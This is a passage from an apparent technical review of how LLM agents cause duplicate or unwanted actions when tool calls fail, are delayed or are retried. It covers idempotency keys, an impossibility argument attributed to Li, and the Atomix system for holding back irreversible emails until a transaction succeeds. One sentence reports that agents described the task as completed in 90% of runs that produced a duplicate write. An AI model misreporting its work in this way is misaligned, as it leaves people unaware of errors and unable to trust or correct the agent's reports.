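| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an error | 8% |
| It timed out and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When only the reply was lost, the models usually checked whether the action had happened before trying again. This check failed when the request was delayed. The agent found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original arrived as well. When a request was delivered twice, the agent saw an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

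A model cannot solve the problem of delayed requests, however careful it is. Li proves this by comparing two situations. In the first, the original request is lost, and an agent that always completes the task within some time $T$ must resend the request within that time. In the second, the original is delayed by more than $T$ plus the time the service takes to show new records. The agent sees the same things in both situations until it resends, so it resends in both, and in the second the delayed original then creates a duplicate. This makes the first of Trofimov and Novikov's limits precise.

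Waiting longer helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When every delay was 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking got the correct result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour got the correct result in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When a program automatically attached a key to every write, 94% of runs were correct, at a minute and a half per run.

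Agents readily used idempotency keys when the services accepted them. Letting agents supply keys for every write that needed one, without the program that attached them, cut duplicates from 28% to 4% of runs. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents omitted the key on their first attempt or changed it when retrying. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), software computes the key from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and the approximate time. The software should compute the key once and store it, because a retry some minutes later could otherwise get a different key.

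Giving agents a way to check whether a write took effect can even lead to more duplicates. In runs where some or all of the original request took effect, the strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of the writes they could look up afterwards, but only 13% of those they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a person. Li's simulated person always knew the answer, so asking would probably work less well in a real office.

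When the connecting software silently resent failed requests, as many programs do by default, the share of runs with the correct result fell from 72% to 50%. A host that retries a call because of a false `idempotentHint` would run the same risk. People would often not find out about the duplicates, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced one.

When a tool accepts keys, its interface can declare that repeating a call with the same key has no further effect, and the service itself enforces this. If `archive_project` accepted keys, an agent that lost the reply could safely try again, and the members would still get the first courtesy notice but not a second. Li recommends that protocols such as MCP add a standard argument for keys, a declared way to check each write, and published limits on delays.

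### Holding effects back until the task succeeds

Keys don't help when an agent sends an email once and the rest of the task then fails. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, present a program that holds such effects back. Each tool gets an adapter, a short piece of code that declares which resources a call touches and whether anyone can undo its effects. Atomix groups calls that belong together into a transaction. For an agent that books a trip and then sends a confirmation, it works as follows:

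1. The agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car. Someone can cancel these, so the calls run immediately and return real confirmations.
2. The agent sends the confirmation email. Nobody can take an email back, so Atomix holds it and replies that it is in a queue.
3. The software that runs the agent closes the transaction to further calls. Atomix then waits until earlier work on the same resources has finished.
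4. If everything has succeeded, Atomix sends the email. If the flight booking has failed, it discards the email and cancels the other reservations.

The researchers tested this on 500 emails from transactions that failed or the agent abandoned, and on 500 from successful ones. Atomix held back all the unwanted emails and sent all the valid ones. A method that only undoes effects afterwards sent 80% of the unwanted emails, and one that restores the agent to an earlier saved state sent 40%.

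Two older techniques also held back every unwanted email. Atomix's advantage is convenience: its adapter took 17 lines of code, while the others needed 30 and 50 lines for each tool. In customer-service tasks where 30% of calls failed, 17 of 30 runs with Atomix ended cleanly. Restoring a saved state did about as well, with 16 clean runs, but that method can't recall an email that has already been sent.

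Atomix relies on its adapters' declarations. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Atomix also can't control a call that bypasses its adapters, or anything that happens inside a tool. It could delay the whole call to `archive_project`, but once the call ran, the server would move the files and send its notice together.

Outsiders can see reservations and other reversible effects before the transaction ends, so they may react to a booking that the agent later cancels. If a transaction contains two emails and the second fails, the first has already been sent. Atomix records what happened but can't prevent the problem, as Trofimov and Novikov's fourth limit implies. The prototype runs as a single process, and its developers don't claim that it prevents duplicates across several machines or after every kind of crash.
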